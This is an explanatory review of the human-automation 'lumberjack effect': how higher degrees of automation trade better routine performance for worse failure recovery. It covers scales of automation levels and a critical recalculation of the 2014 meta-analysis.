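# The trade-off between routine performance and failure recovery as automation increases

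## What the trade-off claims

Automation is a machine or program doing part of a task that a person would otherwise do, such as an autopilot holding an aircraft's altitude or software reading a heart trace and suggesting a diagnosis. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have known for decades that automation can both help and harm the people who rely on it. Many also claim that the more of a task automation does, the better person and machine perform while it works, and the worse the person copes when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

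An experiment with a simulated robot arm illustrates both halves of the trade-off. Christopher Wickens, the Colorado State University psychologist who named the effect, described the experiment to a NASA audience in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021). Participants had to move the arm to a target without hitting anything, working out its position from three camera views, a skill that takes astronauts a lot of training. In one condition they steered by hand without help. In a second, an orange line on the display showed how far the arm had strayed from the right path. In a third, an autopilot followed the line. The aids made no errors during several hours of practice or on the first six trials of the experiment. Speed and accuracy improved with the line and improved further with the autopilot.

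On the seventh trial the experimenters supplied wrong coordinates. The orange line now led into a table, the autopilot followed it, and the warning that normally sounded near a hazard also failed. The experimenters counted how often the arm hit the table or entered a forbidden zone. Participants did worst with the autopilot, the aid that had helped them most. With the line alone, they did only slightly worse than with no aid.

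The first six trials measured routine performance, which is how well the person and the automation do the task together while the automation works as intended. The seventh measured failure recovery, which is how well the person detects an automation failure and does the task despite it. *Understanding human management of automation errors* (McBride, Rogers and Fisk, 2013) divides recovery into detecting, understanding and correcting the error, and a person can fail at any of the three. Someone watching the robot arm had to notice that it was heading for the table, realise that the guidance was at fault, and steer away in time.

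Wickens builds up to the trade-off in steps. Automation helps, or nobody would use it. It can fail, and when it does, people sometimes respond badly. Few people would dispute these points, and they give a designer no reason to prefer less automation to more. The next step is the lumberjack effect, the claim that a higher degree of automation brings larger benefits when the automation is correct and larger problems when it is not. "Degree of automation" ranks systems by how much the automation does. A complete test needs at least four measurements, because it has to compare a lower and a higher degree of automation both when the aid works and when it fails. An experiment that records only failures can test whether the problems grow with the degree of automation, but not whether the benefits do.

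### When an aid stops and when it is wrong

An aid can fail its user in two basic ways, the first of which is to stop working. When a calculator's battery dies or a navigation screen goes blank, the person has to take over the whole task, which researchers call a return to manual. The user usually notices the failure at once, but may have trouble continuing because they have forgotten how to do long division or don't know how far the task had got.

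Alternatively, the aid may keep running but give wrong output, as the orange line did. Nothing looks broken, so the user has to find the error before recovery can begin. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, an article on machine learning in medicine, gives a hypothetical example in which a usually reliable system meets a kind of case that its training data did not cover. The system still confidently predicts a low risk of cancer, and a busy clinician stops considering alternatives. *Black Box Warning*, an article on the use of language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of real heart traces that a machine had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of the cases led to unnecessary drugs. The figures have no comparison group of clinicians reading the traces unaided,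 so they show that people followed a wrong aid, but not that a higher degree of automation made matters worse.

An aid can also err by giving no alert when it would normally have raised one. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) linked incorrect advice with automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when it is wrong. They linked missing advice with complacency, which means checking automation too little because it has been reliable. The two overlap, and many researchers also count it as automation bias when someone overlooks a problem because the automation did not flag it.

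Switching an aid off tests a person's remaining skill and knowledge of the situation, while making it give wrong output also tests whether the person was checking it. Researchers still disagree about what else counts as a "failure", for instance whether the word covers automation that works exactly as its makers intended but not as its user expects.

### Workload and situation awareness

Nearly every explanation of the effect refers to workload, the mental effort that a task demands. Experimenters measure it by asking people to rate their effort, or by testing how well they do a second task at the same time, since a demanding first task should leave less attention for the second.

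The human factors researcher Mica Endsley defined situation awareness as having three levels: perceiving what is happening in a system, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. One way to measure it is to ask people about the state of the task. In an air traffic control experiment that Wickens describes, a typical question was about the relative altitude of a particular flight.

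Lower workload is one of the main reasons to automate, but it may also be what first weakens recovery from failures. People with less to do can turn to other tasks, and then they check the automated process less often. Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, describes problems at Endsley's first two levels of situation awareness. In perception, people stop monitoring and miss the failure. In understanding, they do not know what the automation was doing when it failed, so they intervene wrongly, too late or not at all. He attributes part of the loss of understanding to the "generation effect", a finding from memory research that people remember better what they have produced themselves. Operators who no longer choose the actions therefore remember less about the state of the system.

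This explanation is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than for the effect itself. In his NASA talk, Wickens noted that the loss of situation awareness was weak, though statistically significant, in the 2014 meta-analysis that is the main evidence for the claim, and that a correlation between lost awareness and poor recovery does not show that one causes the other. Automation does not always reduce workload either. In a 1980 study, a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

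### How the idea developed

Researchers first asked whether people notice a fault sooner when they control a system or when they watch an autopilot control it. In *The Internal Model*, a study done at the University of Illinois in the late 1970s, Kessel and Wickens gave eighteen students a screen on which a cursor had to follow a moving target. Some steered the cursor by hand, and others watched a simulated autopilot steer it. Several times in each two-and-a-half-minute trial, the experimenters suddenly changed how the cursor responded to the controls, and the students had to pull a trigger when they noticed.

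The students who were steering noticed the fault faster and more accurately than those who were monitoring. Kessel and Wickens then had two of the groups swap roles. Students who had steered first became better monitors than students who had only monitored, while practice at monitoring gave at most a small, temporary advantage in steering. Steering probably helps because people at the controls can feel a change as well as see it, and can test a suspicion by making a movement and watching the result. The fault was in the system being controlled, not in the autopilot, so the experiment is better evidence of what people lose by not doing a task themselves than of how they respond when an automated aid fails.

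Other experiments from the period pointed the opposite way. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, reviews them and calls the research sparse and contradictory. In one, Ephrath and Curry had fifteen professional pilots land a flight simulator with no visibility while varying how much of the flying the autopilot did. The pilots took longer to detect failures in an axis of flight they were controlling by hand, and they missed failures only in those axes. Gawron attributes the conflicting results to differences in task difficulty. Following a target on a screen leaves a person enough attention to notice the useful clues that come from controlling by hand, but landing an aircraft blind does not. Ephrath and Young (1981), in *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures*, found a similar split for control performance, with manual control better on a single simple loop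 and the autopilot better in a cockpit simulator. There was therefore already reason to doubt that taking a person out of control always harms their performance.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) supplied the argument that most later work builds on. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, where machines ran normal operations and people took over when something went wrong. Designers often saw operators as unreliable and tried to remove them. They left operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, with little thought about whether operators could do them.

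Bainbridge expected trouble because physical skills deteriorate without use, especially timing and judging how hard to push a control, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need time to build a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time, and needs more skill than usual because the plant is probably behaving oddly.

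Monitoring does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can replace human monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She called the operator's task impossible when a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than he does, since he then has no sound basis for judging when the computer is wrong.

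Bainbridge ended with the irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. This is close to the lumberjack effect, but she argued from scattered studies and industrial experience, and mostly contrasted manual with automatic control. She did not rank systems by how much they automate or measure how much each increase in automation impairs recovery from failures.

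Later researchers did compare different degrees of automation. Gawron describes an experiment from 2000 in which thirty maritime students diagnosed faults with one of two systems. One made the student enter the relevant values, and the other produced the diagnosis by itself. Both gave the same advice, yet students with the fully automatic system took more incorrect actions. When the experimenters removed both systems, the students who had entered values worked in a more structured way.

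Wickens and his colleagues drew a general claim from results of this kind. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a 2020 reply to critics, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues put it as "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". Their example is a computer aid that helps surgeons navigate inside the body. With a more highly automated version, surgeons should work faster, more accurately and with less effort as long as it is reliable, but their performance should suffer more when it fails or makes an error.

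### What is at stake for a designer

A company adopts a system for its routine gains, which appear every day and which a short trial can measure. The losses appear only in rare events. If an aid fails once in a thousand uses, a trial of two hundred uses has about an 82 percent chance of containing no failure, and the most automated version on offer would probably look like the best one. Wickens borrows the phrase "black swan" for such failures. Some users do meet them, but a typical user never does and doesn't expect to. He argues that the first failure is the worst because it takes people completely by surprise.

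If the lumberjack effect holds, a designer who chooses a system by its routine performance will tend to choose the one with the poorest failure recovery. Wickens therefore advises against very high degrees of automation where safety is critical. A lower degree gives up some of the routine benefit every day to limit a loss that may never happen. Whether that is worthwhile depends on three questions.

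The first question is whether the pattern is real. Individual experiments disagree, and much of the support comes from pooling small experiments, most of which tested students. The second is what causes the pattern. If the cause is lost skill, regular practice might help. If people have stopped checking the automation, or cannot see what it is doing, a better display might help more, perhaps without reducing routine performance. The third is where the pattern stops holding. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested professional operators in a simulated nuclear control room and found no sign of the trade-off in the operators' performance. They concluded that the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex systems. Wickens and colleagues reject that conclusion, but concede that it is still unclear whether the model applies to complex systems in real workplaces.

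## How degrees of automation are ranked

The lumberjack effect is a claim about degrees of automation, so testing it requires deciding which of two systems is more automated. This is easy with a hand drill and an unattended robot, but harder when one cockpit computer points out the nearest aircraft and another proposes a turn. Researchers have proposed several ways to rank systems since the 1970s. The one used in the trade-off research can order many pairs of systems, but not all.

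### Ten levels on one scale

Designers used to assign each task to a person or a machine, depending on which did it better, so a task was either automated or not. The psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues published a well-known list to guide this choice in 1951, and *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, by the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan, contains a similar one. Machines respond faster to control signals and apply force more smoothly, while people are better at reasoning inductively and exercising judgment.

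Sheridan and his colleague William Verplank wanted to counter that either-or view. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, for jobs such as searching the seabed and recovering objects. An operator could direct every movement or leave the whole job to a computer, and there were many arrangements in between. Sheridan and Verplank arranged them in ten levels, which engineers still reproduce, as in slides for GSAW (2020), a workshop on ground systems for spacecraft. In plain words, the levels are:

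1. The person does the whole task.
2. The computer offers options.
3. The computer offers options and suggests one.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to take it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and carries it out unless the person stops it within a set time.
7. The computer acts and tells the person afterwards.
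8. The computer acts and tells the person if asked.
9. The computer acts and tells the person only if it is programmed to do so in that case.
10. The computer decides and acts without involving the person at all.

Small differences on this scale can matter a great deal when the computer is wrong. The computer does the same work at levels 5 and 6, but if a distracted operator does nothing, a bad action goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5. From level 7 upwards, the operator has no say before the computer acts, and the levels differ only in what the operator finds out.

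The scale therefore combines several things, including who thinks of the options, who chooses, who must consent and who is told about the result. Nearly all of it concerns choosing and acting, so it has no obvious place for a monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient's heart rate drops, or for software that diagnoses a disease and leaves the treatment to the doctor. These systems also do work that a person would otherwise do, and they can be wrong.

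### Four stages, each with its own levels

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) added a second dimension, the kind of work the automation does. They divided a task into four stages that automation can perform, modelled on how a person handles information: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out.

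Hospital equipment can illustrate all four stages. At the first stage, a system draws the staff's attention to an abnormal symptom. At the second, it combines several symptoms into a diagnosis. At the third, it recommends a treatment, and at the fourth it delivers the treatment, for instance by pumping a drug into the patient's vein.

Within each stage, the automation can do more or less of the work. Wickens's slides for a NASA audience show this with an aid that helps pilots avoid collisions. A display that helps the pilot assess the situation can show all nearby traffic, a low level of automation, or only the aircraft most likely to be a threat, a high level. To help the pilot decide, the aid can offer a choice, such as climbing or turning left, or it can just call out "climb". The more the aid narrows down what the pilot has to consider, the higher the level.

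A system can have a different level of automation at each stage. A hospital could automate diagnosis completely and leave the choice of treatment to a physician, or have a physician make the diagnosis unaided and enter it into a computer that selects the treatment. A single scale from 1 to 10 cannot describe these arrangements properly, because each is highly automated at one stage and manual at the other.

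The two publications also had different aims. Critics complained that the 1978 levels gave designers no guidance, and Sheridan replies in his book that the original report was never meant to give any. Parasuraman and colleagues, however, offered their model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Much of the later argument is about whether it can serve that purpose.

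### Endsley and Kaber's alternative

Mica Endsley and David Kaber proposed a different scale in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They wanted intermediate levels that would keep operators involved, hoping to preserve their situation awareness and ability to take over. They split a task into four functions: monitoring the system, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Each of their ten levels assigns every function to the person, the computer or both.

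| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
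| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

In Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer first appears as an adviser and begins to act only at level 5. At levels 2 and 3 of Endsley and Kaber's scale, the computer instead helps with the physical work or takes it over, while the person still makes every decision, as a driver does when setting a simple cruise control. Their scale also covers monitoring, which the older one leaves out. But it has no separate levels for a veto or for reporting back to the operator, so it cannot distinguish a system that waits for approval from one that acts unless somebody objects.

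The levels in the table run from 1 to 10, but the computer's share of the work does not grow at every step. From batch processing to shared control, the computer starts helping to generate options, but the person takes back part of implementing them. From blended decision making to a rigid system, the computer takes over generating options entirely but no longer helps select one. Whether such a step increases automation depends on how much weight each function gets, and the scale has no rule for weighting them.

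### The degree of automation

Wickens and his colleagues wanted a single ordering that they could apply to experiments with very different equipment. They combined stages and levels into the degree of automation, which the 2014 meta-analysis of the lumberjack effect used to compare systems. It rests on three postulates, each of which assumes that everything else about the systems is equal:

- A higher level within a stage is more automation.
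- A later stage is more automation than an earlier one.
- It follows that automating more stages, at higher levels, is more automation.

In the robot-arm experiment, for example, the autopilot had the higher degree of automation because it did everything the guidance line did and also steered.

These postulates are conventions, and the ranking is meaningful only if researchers agree to them. The second, which ranks automation of later stages higher, is the most open to question. Suppose a nurse works out a dose and types it into an infusion pump, which delivers it. In another ward, software diagnoses the patient and the staff do everything else by hand. Under the second postulate, the pump is more automated, although the nurse made every decision and the pump only delivered the fluid. Such awkward comparisons are rare in practice, because systems that automate a later stage usually automate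 the earlier ones too.

The 2014 meta-analysis distinguished four ways in which two systems can differ. The collision-avoidance aid can supply an example of each.

| How the designs differ | Design A | Design B | Which is more automated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level only | Show all nearby aircraft | Show only the likeliest threat | B |
| Stage only | Show all nearby aircraft | Offer "climb or turn left" | B |
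| Later stage and higher level | Show all nearby aircraft | Command "climb" | B |
| Later stage but lower level | Show only the likeliest threat | Offer "climb or turn left" | No answer |

In the bottom row, design A does a lot of work at an early stage, deciding on the pilot's behalf which aircraft matter. Design B does a little work at a later stage, suggesting manoeuvres but leaving the choice open. The first postulate ranks A higher and the second ranks B higher, and none of the three determines which should take precedence.

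If an early stage gets one point and a late stage two, and a low level gets one point and a high level two, both designs in the bottom row of the table total three. But the postulates require only that a late stage count for more than an early one, so a late stage could just as well be worth three points. Design B would then score four and design A three. If a late stage is worth two points and a high level three, design A scores four and design B three. All three scoring systems satisfy the postulates and give the same ranking in every other row. To rank the two designs in the bottom row, researchers would have to measure stages and levels in a common unit, and nobody has shown how to do that.

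The meta-analysis excluded such pairs from its ranking on the grounds that none of its eighteen studies involved one. However, one of those studies was Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment, and the step from batch processing to shared control in its scale seems to reduce automation at a later stage and increase it at an earlier one. This would affect the analysis only if the ranking followed the numbering of the experiment's levels across that step.

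### What a rank order can support

When the postulates can rank two degrees of automation, they establish only which is higher, not by how much. In the first of the three scoring systems, commanding "climb" scores four and showing all the traffic scores two, while in the other two systems the scores are five and two. The command ranks higher in all three, but the ratio between the scores depends on the system.

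Researchers need only rank degrees of automation to test the basic claim of the lumberjack effect. For example, an experimenter can build three versions of an aid, rank them, and check whether routine performance improves and failure recovery worsens from each version to the next. The meta-analysis did this across its studies with a statistic that compares two rankings and ignores the size of the steps between them.

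Other conclusions need more than a rank order, such as whether recovery worsens steadily or suddenly as automation increases. Suppose that people recover from a failure in ten seconds with the lowest-ranked version, fifteen with the next and twenty with the highest. Recovery time rises by five seconds at each step, but the steps in automation may be unequal. If the second version is only slightly more automated than the first, and the third is far more automated than either, most of the damage per unit of automation comes early. A designer needs to know this to find the point at which recovery collapses. Researchers can still identify a particular change between two designs that seems to matter, such as the move from analysing information to selecting actions.

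The same system can also have different ranks in different studies. The meta-analysis ranked conditions separately for each study, giving manual performance a rank of 0 and numbering the automated conditions upwards from 1. A diagnostic aid therefore has rank 2 in an experiment that compares it with an alarm, but rank 1 in an experiment that compares it with a system that also administers the treatment.

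Advice to choose a "medium" degree of automation is imprecise because the ranking depends on which versions are compared. The middle version of three becomes the lowest if the designer removes the simplest one and adds a more advanced one. Advice that names a stage, such as having the person continue to choose the action, is much easier to follow.

### Whether the scales help designers

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue on these scales. Kaber, who had helped create one of the scales, wrote the lead article, and other specialists replied. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he discussed critics' claims that designers should avoid some levels altogether, that the levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, and that they do not address the right design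 question.

Kaber was also troubled by the inconsistent results of experiments that compared levels of automation. He accepted that theoretical descriptions of levels are of little use to designers if nobody can connect them to how people perform, but he still wanted to improve the scales and keep using them. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) summarises his proposal to describe in much more detail how people respond at each level. His example was the scale for automated driving published by the engineering society SAE, which runs from no automation to full automation. He wanted the description of each level to include its implications for the driver's performance, workload and situation awareness, both in normal driving and when something goes wrong.

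Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the approach he had helped to develop. He described the origins of stages and levels and argued that both simplifying and elaborating the trade-off model could address some of Kaber's concerns. His collision-avoidance example shows one possible simplification, reducing the four stages to two: assessing the situation and deciding what to do. According to Kaber, Wickens thought elaboration was necessary because people's responses do not change smoothly from one level to the next. Both proposals seem reasonable. Designers can apply a two-stage model quickly, while a more elaborate one may fit the evidence better but require more data than anyone has.

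In their reply, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning focused on the lack of data and thought that researchers should at least consider abandoning the scales. They quoted Price, who had warned in 1985 that methods for dividing work between people and machines depended on large quantities of performance data that did not exist and probably never would. More than thirty years later, they thought he had been right. Kaber's more detailed levels would need still more data. Jamieson and Skraaning also pointed out that the few experiments with experienced participants in the 2014 meta-analysis, and their own nuclear simulator study, gave little support to the predictions. They accepted, however, that the scales might predict performance in simple work settings.

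Kaber wanted to keep the scales because they are handy and researchers have nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning rejected both reasons. They argued that a handy model is no help if it predicts poorly, and that a failed theory does not become sound because nothing has replaced it. They also disputed Kaber's description of the research as being in its infancy, since by their count it began 65 years earlier with Fitts's list of 1951.

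There is also evidence that practitioners struggle to apply the scales. According to a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, several airlines began with policies that defined cockpit automation as a simple hierarchy of levels. After some experience with training and flying, they found that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer separately and in different combinations. The airlines then changed their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger said his technical group had spent five or six meetings on the scales. When he asked whether anyone at the workshop found them useful, nobody said yes.

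The airline example is a serious objection to a single list of levels. It is less clearly an objection to combining stages and levels, which allows a system to be highly automated in one respect and manual in another. But the combinations are still hard to rank. With only three levels (none, low and high) at each of the four stages, there are 81 possible designs and 3,240 pairs of designs. One design is at least as automated as the other at every stage in only 1,215 of those pairs, or 37.5 percent. The postulate about later stages ranks some of the remaining pairs, but not those where a higher level at an early stage must be compared with a lower level at a late one. Designers do not choose combinations at random, so the proportion may be much higher in real projects. Still, a cockpit or a power plant contains dozens of automatic functions, each with its own stages and levels, and it is hard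 to see how anyone could give the whole system one rank. Jamieson and Skraaning considered a separate hierarchy for each function, but thought it would lead to descriptions of unique situations and no general predictions.

Another complaint was that the scales distract designers from other decisions. When Jamieson and Skraaning helped develop plans for highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automatic agents or with one that coordinated the rest, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. They found no useful guidance in research on levels. According to Kaber's summary of other contributors' replies, Neelam Naikar objected that the scales describe who does what at a given moment but not who could do it if conditions changed, while Endsley thought levels were still useful as one variable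 in a broader model that also covered the interface. Sheridan himself doubted that a science of dividing work between people and machines was achievable, and expected the design of large systems to depend mostly on experience, art and trial and error.

Jamieson and Skraaning's case is strongest for whole workplaces, where a single degree of automation may not exist. It is weaker for a designer choosing between two versions of the same aid, one of which does everything the other does and also selects the action. There the ranking is clear, and the only doubt is whether it predicts anything about performance. In his 2019 review, Kaber recommended a similar use of the scales. At the concept phase, designers would use levels to identify workable divisions of labour, then use the degree of automation to make a first choice among them with failures in mind. In detailed design, they would use both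 again alongside other methods. Kaber's own more descriptive levels would help them project how each design would perform, and the degree of automation would help them find alternative divisions of labour that cope better with failures. For later phases he recommended prototype tests and observation of people at work, which can measure how much performance a given design gains or loses, as a rank order cannot.

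## The 2014 meta-analysis and what its numbers support

By the early 2010s, experiments on degrees of automation had produced conflicting results. Some found that more automation improved routine performance and worsened recovery, some found no such pattern, and some favoured a medium degree. Most were small, so they could easily miss a real difference. Wickens and three other researchers therefore pooled the results in a meta-analysis, published in 2014, and concluded that the results "fairly conclusively" confirm the lumberjack effect.

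The 2014 meta-analysis includes enough of its data for a reader to redo the calculations. The data support the gain in routine performance well. The evidence for worse failure recovery is much weaker, and the claimed reduction in workload fails the paper's own test.

### From eighteen experiments to six measures

The team searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards and asked colleagues about hard-to-obtain technical reports. They kept the eighteen experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure. The tasks included air traffic control, flying drones and managing faults in a simulated spacecraft. The participants were students in all but four experiments.

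The experimenters had measured many things, such as the time people took to find a fault or the accuracy of their decisions. The team sorted these measures into six groups:

- routine performance on the main task, while the automation worked properly
- return to manual on the main task, after the automation had broken down completely
- performance on a second task while the automation worked properly
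- performance on a second task after the breakdown
- subjective workload, usually from a questionnaire
- situation awareness, either from direct questions or from errors that suggested a lack of it

Only two of the eighteen experiments provided data for all six.

Next, the team ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, a concept that Wickens, Li and three others introduced in 2010. One researcher assigned the ranks and two others checked them.

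The team then ranked the conditions, giving them different ranks if their results differed significantly and the same rank if they did not. A difference was significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time. The team used ranks because a conventional meta-analysis averages effect sizes, which express how large each difference was, and few of the original papers reported any.

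Each experiment now had two rankings, one of automation and one of results. The team compared them with Kendall's tau, which is +1 when two rankings agree completely and –1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose an experiment compares aids A, B and C, in rising order of automation. People perform significantly better with C than with A or B, and A and B do not differ. The automation ranks are 1, 2 and 3, and the performance ranks are 1.5, 1.5 and 3. In two of the three pairs, A with C and B with C, the more automated aid has the better result. The third pair, A with B, is a tie.

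Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by a term that allows for ties. That term is the square root of the product of the number of pairs that differ in automation (three) and the number that differ in performance (two). So tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.816. This value, positive or negative, appears four times in the team's table.

Finally, the team averaged the taus for each measure, giving every experiment equal weight, and used a t test to check whether the average differed from zero. The test divides the average by its standard error, which depends on how much the taus vary and how many there are. The tests were one-tailed, so only a result in the predicted direction could count as evidence.

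### Redoing the tests

The table below gives the printed averages and probabilities, along with probabilities recalculated from the individual taus. A two-tailed test is more cautious because it also allows for automation having the opposite effect to the one predicted.

| Measure | Studies | Taus above / at / below zero | Average tau | t | One-tailed p, printed | One-tailed p, recalculated | Two-tailed p, recalculated |
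|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 12 / 3 / 1 | +0.51 | 4.03 | 0.0005 | below 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Return to manual | 9 | 2 / 2 / 5 | –0.34 | –2.18 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.061 |
| Second task, routine | 8 | 3 / 5 / 0 | +0.29 | 2.02 | 0.042 | 0.041 | 0.083 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | 2 / 4 / 6 | –0.24 | –1.28 | 0.056 | 0.113 | 0.226 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | 2 / 4 / 5 | –0.29 | –1.81 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.101 |

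Only three experiments tested a second task after a breakdown, and all three taus were zero.

The evidence that automation improves routine performance is strong. In twelve of sixteen experiments, people and automation together performed better as the degree of automation rose, and the average effect is statistically significant by any reasonable test. The one clear exception was a drone-routing experiment with military personnel, where tau was –0.816.

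For the second task, the paper's table gives an average tau of .291, but its text gives .03. The eight taus do average .291, so the figure in the text is presumably a misprint. Five of the eight are zero, and the team advised caution about this result.

The workload figures contain a more serious error, because the paper prints a probability of .056, half the correct figure. The twelve taus range from –1 in two experiments to about +0.8 and +0.9 in two others, with an average of –0.242 and a standard deviation of 0.652. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of twelve gives a standard error of 0.188, and dividing the average by that gives the printed t of –1.284. With twelve studies, chance alone would produce a t that low about 11 percent of the time. Someone may have halved a one-tailed probability as if it were two-tailed.

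The t value of –1.284 falls short of the paper's critical value of –1.363. The critical values in the table are for a one-tailed test at the 10 percent level, which is more lenient than the 5 percent level the team used to rank the original results. At 5 percent, t would have to reach –1.796. The team described the workload result as a weak trend and called for more research, but still listed lower workload among the benefits of a higher degree of automation.

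A later meta-analysis of driving provides a check on the workload claim. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) covered 41 studies with 1,482 participants, comparing manual driving with partially automated driving, in which the car controls steering and speed while the driver supervises. Unlike the 2014 team, they pooled effect sizes, and they included heart rate, brain activity and reaction-time tests as well as people's own ratings. They found no significant difference in workload.

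Vasta and Biondi compared only one degree of automation with none, so their result does not show what happens as the degree rises. An average close to zero can also hide opposite effects. They cite one experiment in which drivers rated their workload lower with automation and another in which it was higher. The experimenters attributed the increase to the effort of supervising the system for a long time. The second result is a problem for the 2014 team's reasoning that a higher degree reduces workload almost by definition, because the machine does more and the person does less. The team did allow for exceptions where automation creates demanding new tasks, and supervision may often be one.

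Drivers in the same meta-analysis were nevertheless more likely to look away from the road and do other things when the automation was on. People may therefore stop watching a system even when their measured workload does not change.

### How strong the evidence on recovery is

Return to manual is the paper's only direct measure of how well people do the main task after a failure, and only nine experiments provided it. The average tau of –0.34 is significant in a one-tailed test but not in a two-tailed one, where p is about .06. A one-tailed test is defensible because the theory predicts a direction, but the opposite result was a real possibility. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, described an earlier experiment in which people returned to manual control more successfully after using the most automated aid.

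A t test also assumes that the data roughly follow a bell curve, which is doubtful for nine taus that can take only a few values. A simpler test avoids that assumption by treating each tau as equally likely to be positive or negative if the degree of automation made no difference. Seven of the nine taus are not zero, so there are 128 ways to assign their signs. Six of those give an average at least as low as the observed one, a probability of .047 one-tailed and .094 two-tailed, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

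The nine experiments are also not fully independent. Mica Endsley co-wrote four of them. In four more, students managed faults with an automated aid. Two of those four came from a group at the Technical University of Berlin, which used a revised version of a simulation from earlier research of the same kind. The ninth, with air traffic controllers, was the only one to test professionals, and its tau was zero.

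The two Berlin experiments have taus of –0.82 and –1. The other seven average –0.17 (one-tailed p of about .14), compared with –0.34 for all nine. The result therefore depends heavily on one laboratory, but –0.17 is not a better estimate than –0.34, because experiments shouldn't be discarded for supporting a claim.

A comparison within experiments gives the team firmer support. According to the paper, nine experiments measured both routine performance and return to manual, but its table contains both figures for only eight. In seven of these, tau was higher for routine performance, and in the eighth both taus were zero. If there were no real difference between the two kinds of performance, the probability of a result as lopsided as seven out of seven would be about 1 in 64 in a two-tailed test.

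However, this comparison shows only that a higher degree of automation helps more in routine work than after a breakdown, whereas the lumberjack effect requires recovery to get worse. Only four of the eight experiments had a positive tau for routine performance and a negative one for return to manual. One of these involved controlling a robot remotely, and the other three used a simulated spacecraft. In another three experiments, routine performance improved with no loss after a breakdown, and in one of those recovery improved too.

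### What the rankings leave out

Ranking by significance ignores the size of a difference. If one aid slows recovery by two seconds and another by two minutes, both get the same rank, provided both differences are significant. Small experiments also tend to produce ties, because they often fail to detect real differences. The team acknowledged that this coarse coding may have led it to underestimate the trends. Jamieson and Skraaning, who applied the method to their own data for comparison, said they had lingering doubts about whether it could support conclusions about the effects of automation.

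The number of conditions in an experiment also affects its tau. Suppose people perform significantly better in the most automated condition and equally well in all the others. Tau is then 1 with two conditions, 0.816 with three, 0.707 with four and 0.632 with five. An experiment that compares only two conditions can therefore move the average more than one that tests several degrees of automation, although the second gives a designer more information.

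Ranking manual work as 0 creates a further problem. Suppose an experiment compares manual work with two aids, and people do equally well with both aids and worse without one. Tau is again 0.816. This would look like a benefit from a higher degree of automation, although the more automated aid was no better than the other. Some of the +0.51 for routine performance may therefore reflect the benefit of having any aid at all, which nobody disputes, but the taus alone do not show how much.

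The same ambiguity affects the results on automation's drawbacks. Manzey and colleagues compared manual work with three aids and reported that complacency and automation bias did not depend on the degree of automation. Yet their experiment has a tau of –0.71 for situation awareness, a measure that includes errors caused by following wrong advice. With four conditions, tau is –0.71 if manual work comes out best and the three aids tie, but also if the most automated aid comes out worst and the other three conditions tie. Tau alone therefore does not distinguish these two patterns.

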